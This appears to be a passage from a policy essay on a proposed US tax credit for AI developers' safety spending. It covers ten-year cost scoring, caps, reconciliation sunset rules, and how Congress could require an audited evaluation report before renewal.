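Before Congress votes on a tax bill, its Joint Committee on Taxation estimates the bill's cost, usually over ten years. If five developers each spent a constant $500 million a year on safety work, a 25% volume credit would cost $6.25 billion over ten years. If their spending started at that level and grew by 25% a year, the credit would cost $20.8 billion. Capping total credits at $1 billion a year would reduce the second figure to $9.4 billion, but developers would have to share a fixed sum once claims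 reached the cap.

The ten-year window also makes an ordinary credit look cheaper than a refundable one. In the earlier example, B built up $625 million of credits over five years and could then use $63 million a year, so only $315 million would fall within the ten years. The government would still owe the rest, so a legislator comparing the designs should ask for the cost beyond the window.

Reconciliation rules generally forbid a measure from adding to the deficit after the period it covers. A credit passed that way therefore needs an end date or matching revenue, and the ten-year limit in the 2025 proposal would meet that requirement. But an end date does not guarantee that anyone will check whether the credit works. Congress renewed the general research credit more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015, and once let it lapse for a year, which made it harder for companies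 to plan.

A safety credit's first term should probably be five years rather than ten because AI changes quickly, but the credit has to be evaluated within that time. Britain's tax authority needs about three years to produce audit results for a year's claims. On that schedule, a credit that began in 2028 would have its first reliable error rate in 2031. Congress could require a report by the end of 2031 and let the credit expire a year later unless it voted to renew it.

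The law should specify in advance what the report must measure, starting with researchers' hours, chip-hours used for safety and the share of claims that auditors reject. There are too few developers to form a comparison group, so they would have to supply the same figures for the two years before the credit. An independent body such as the Government Accountability Office should prepare the report, with access to confidential tax records.
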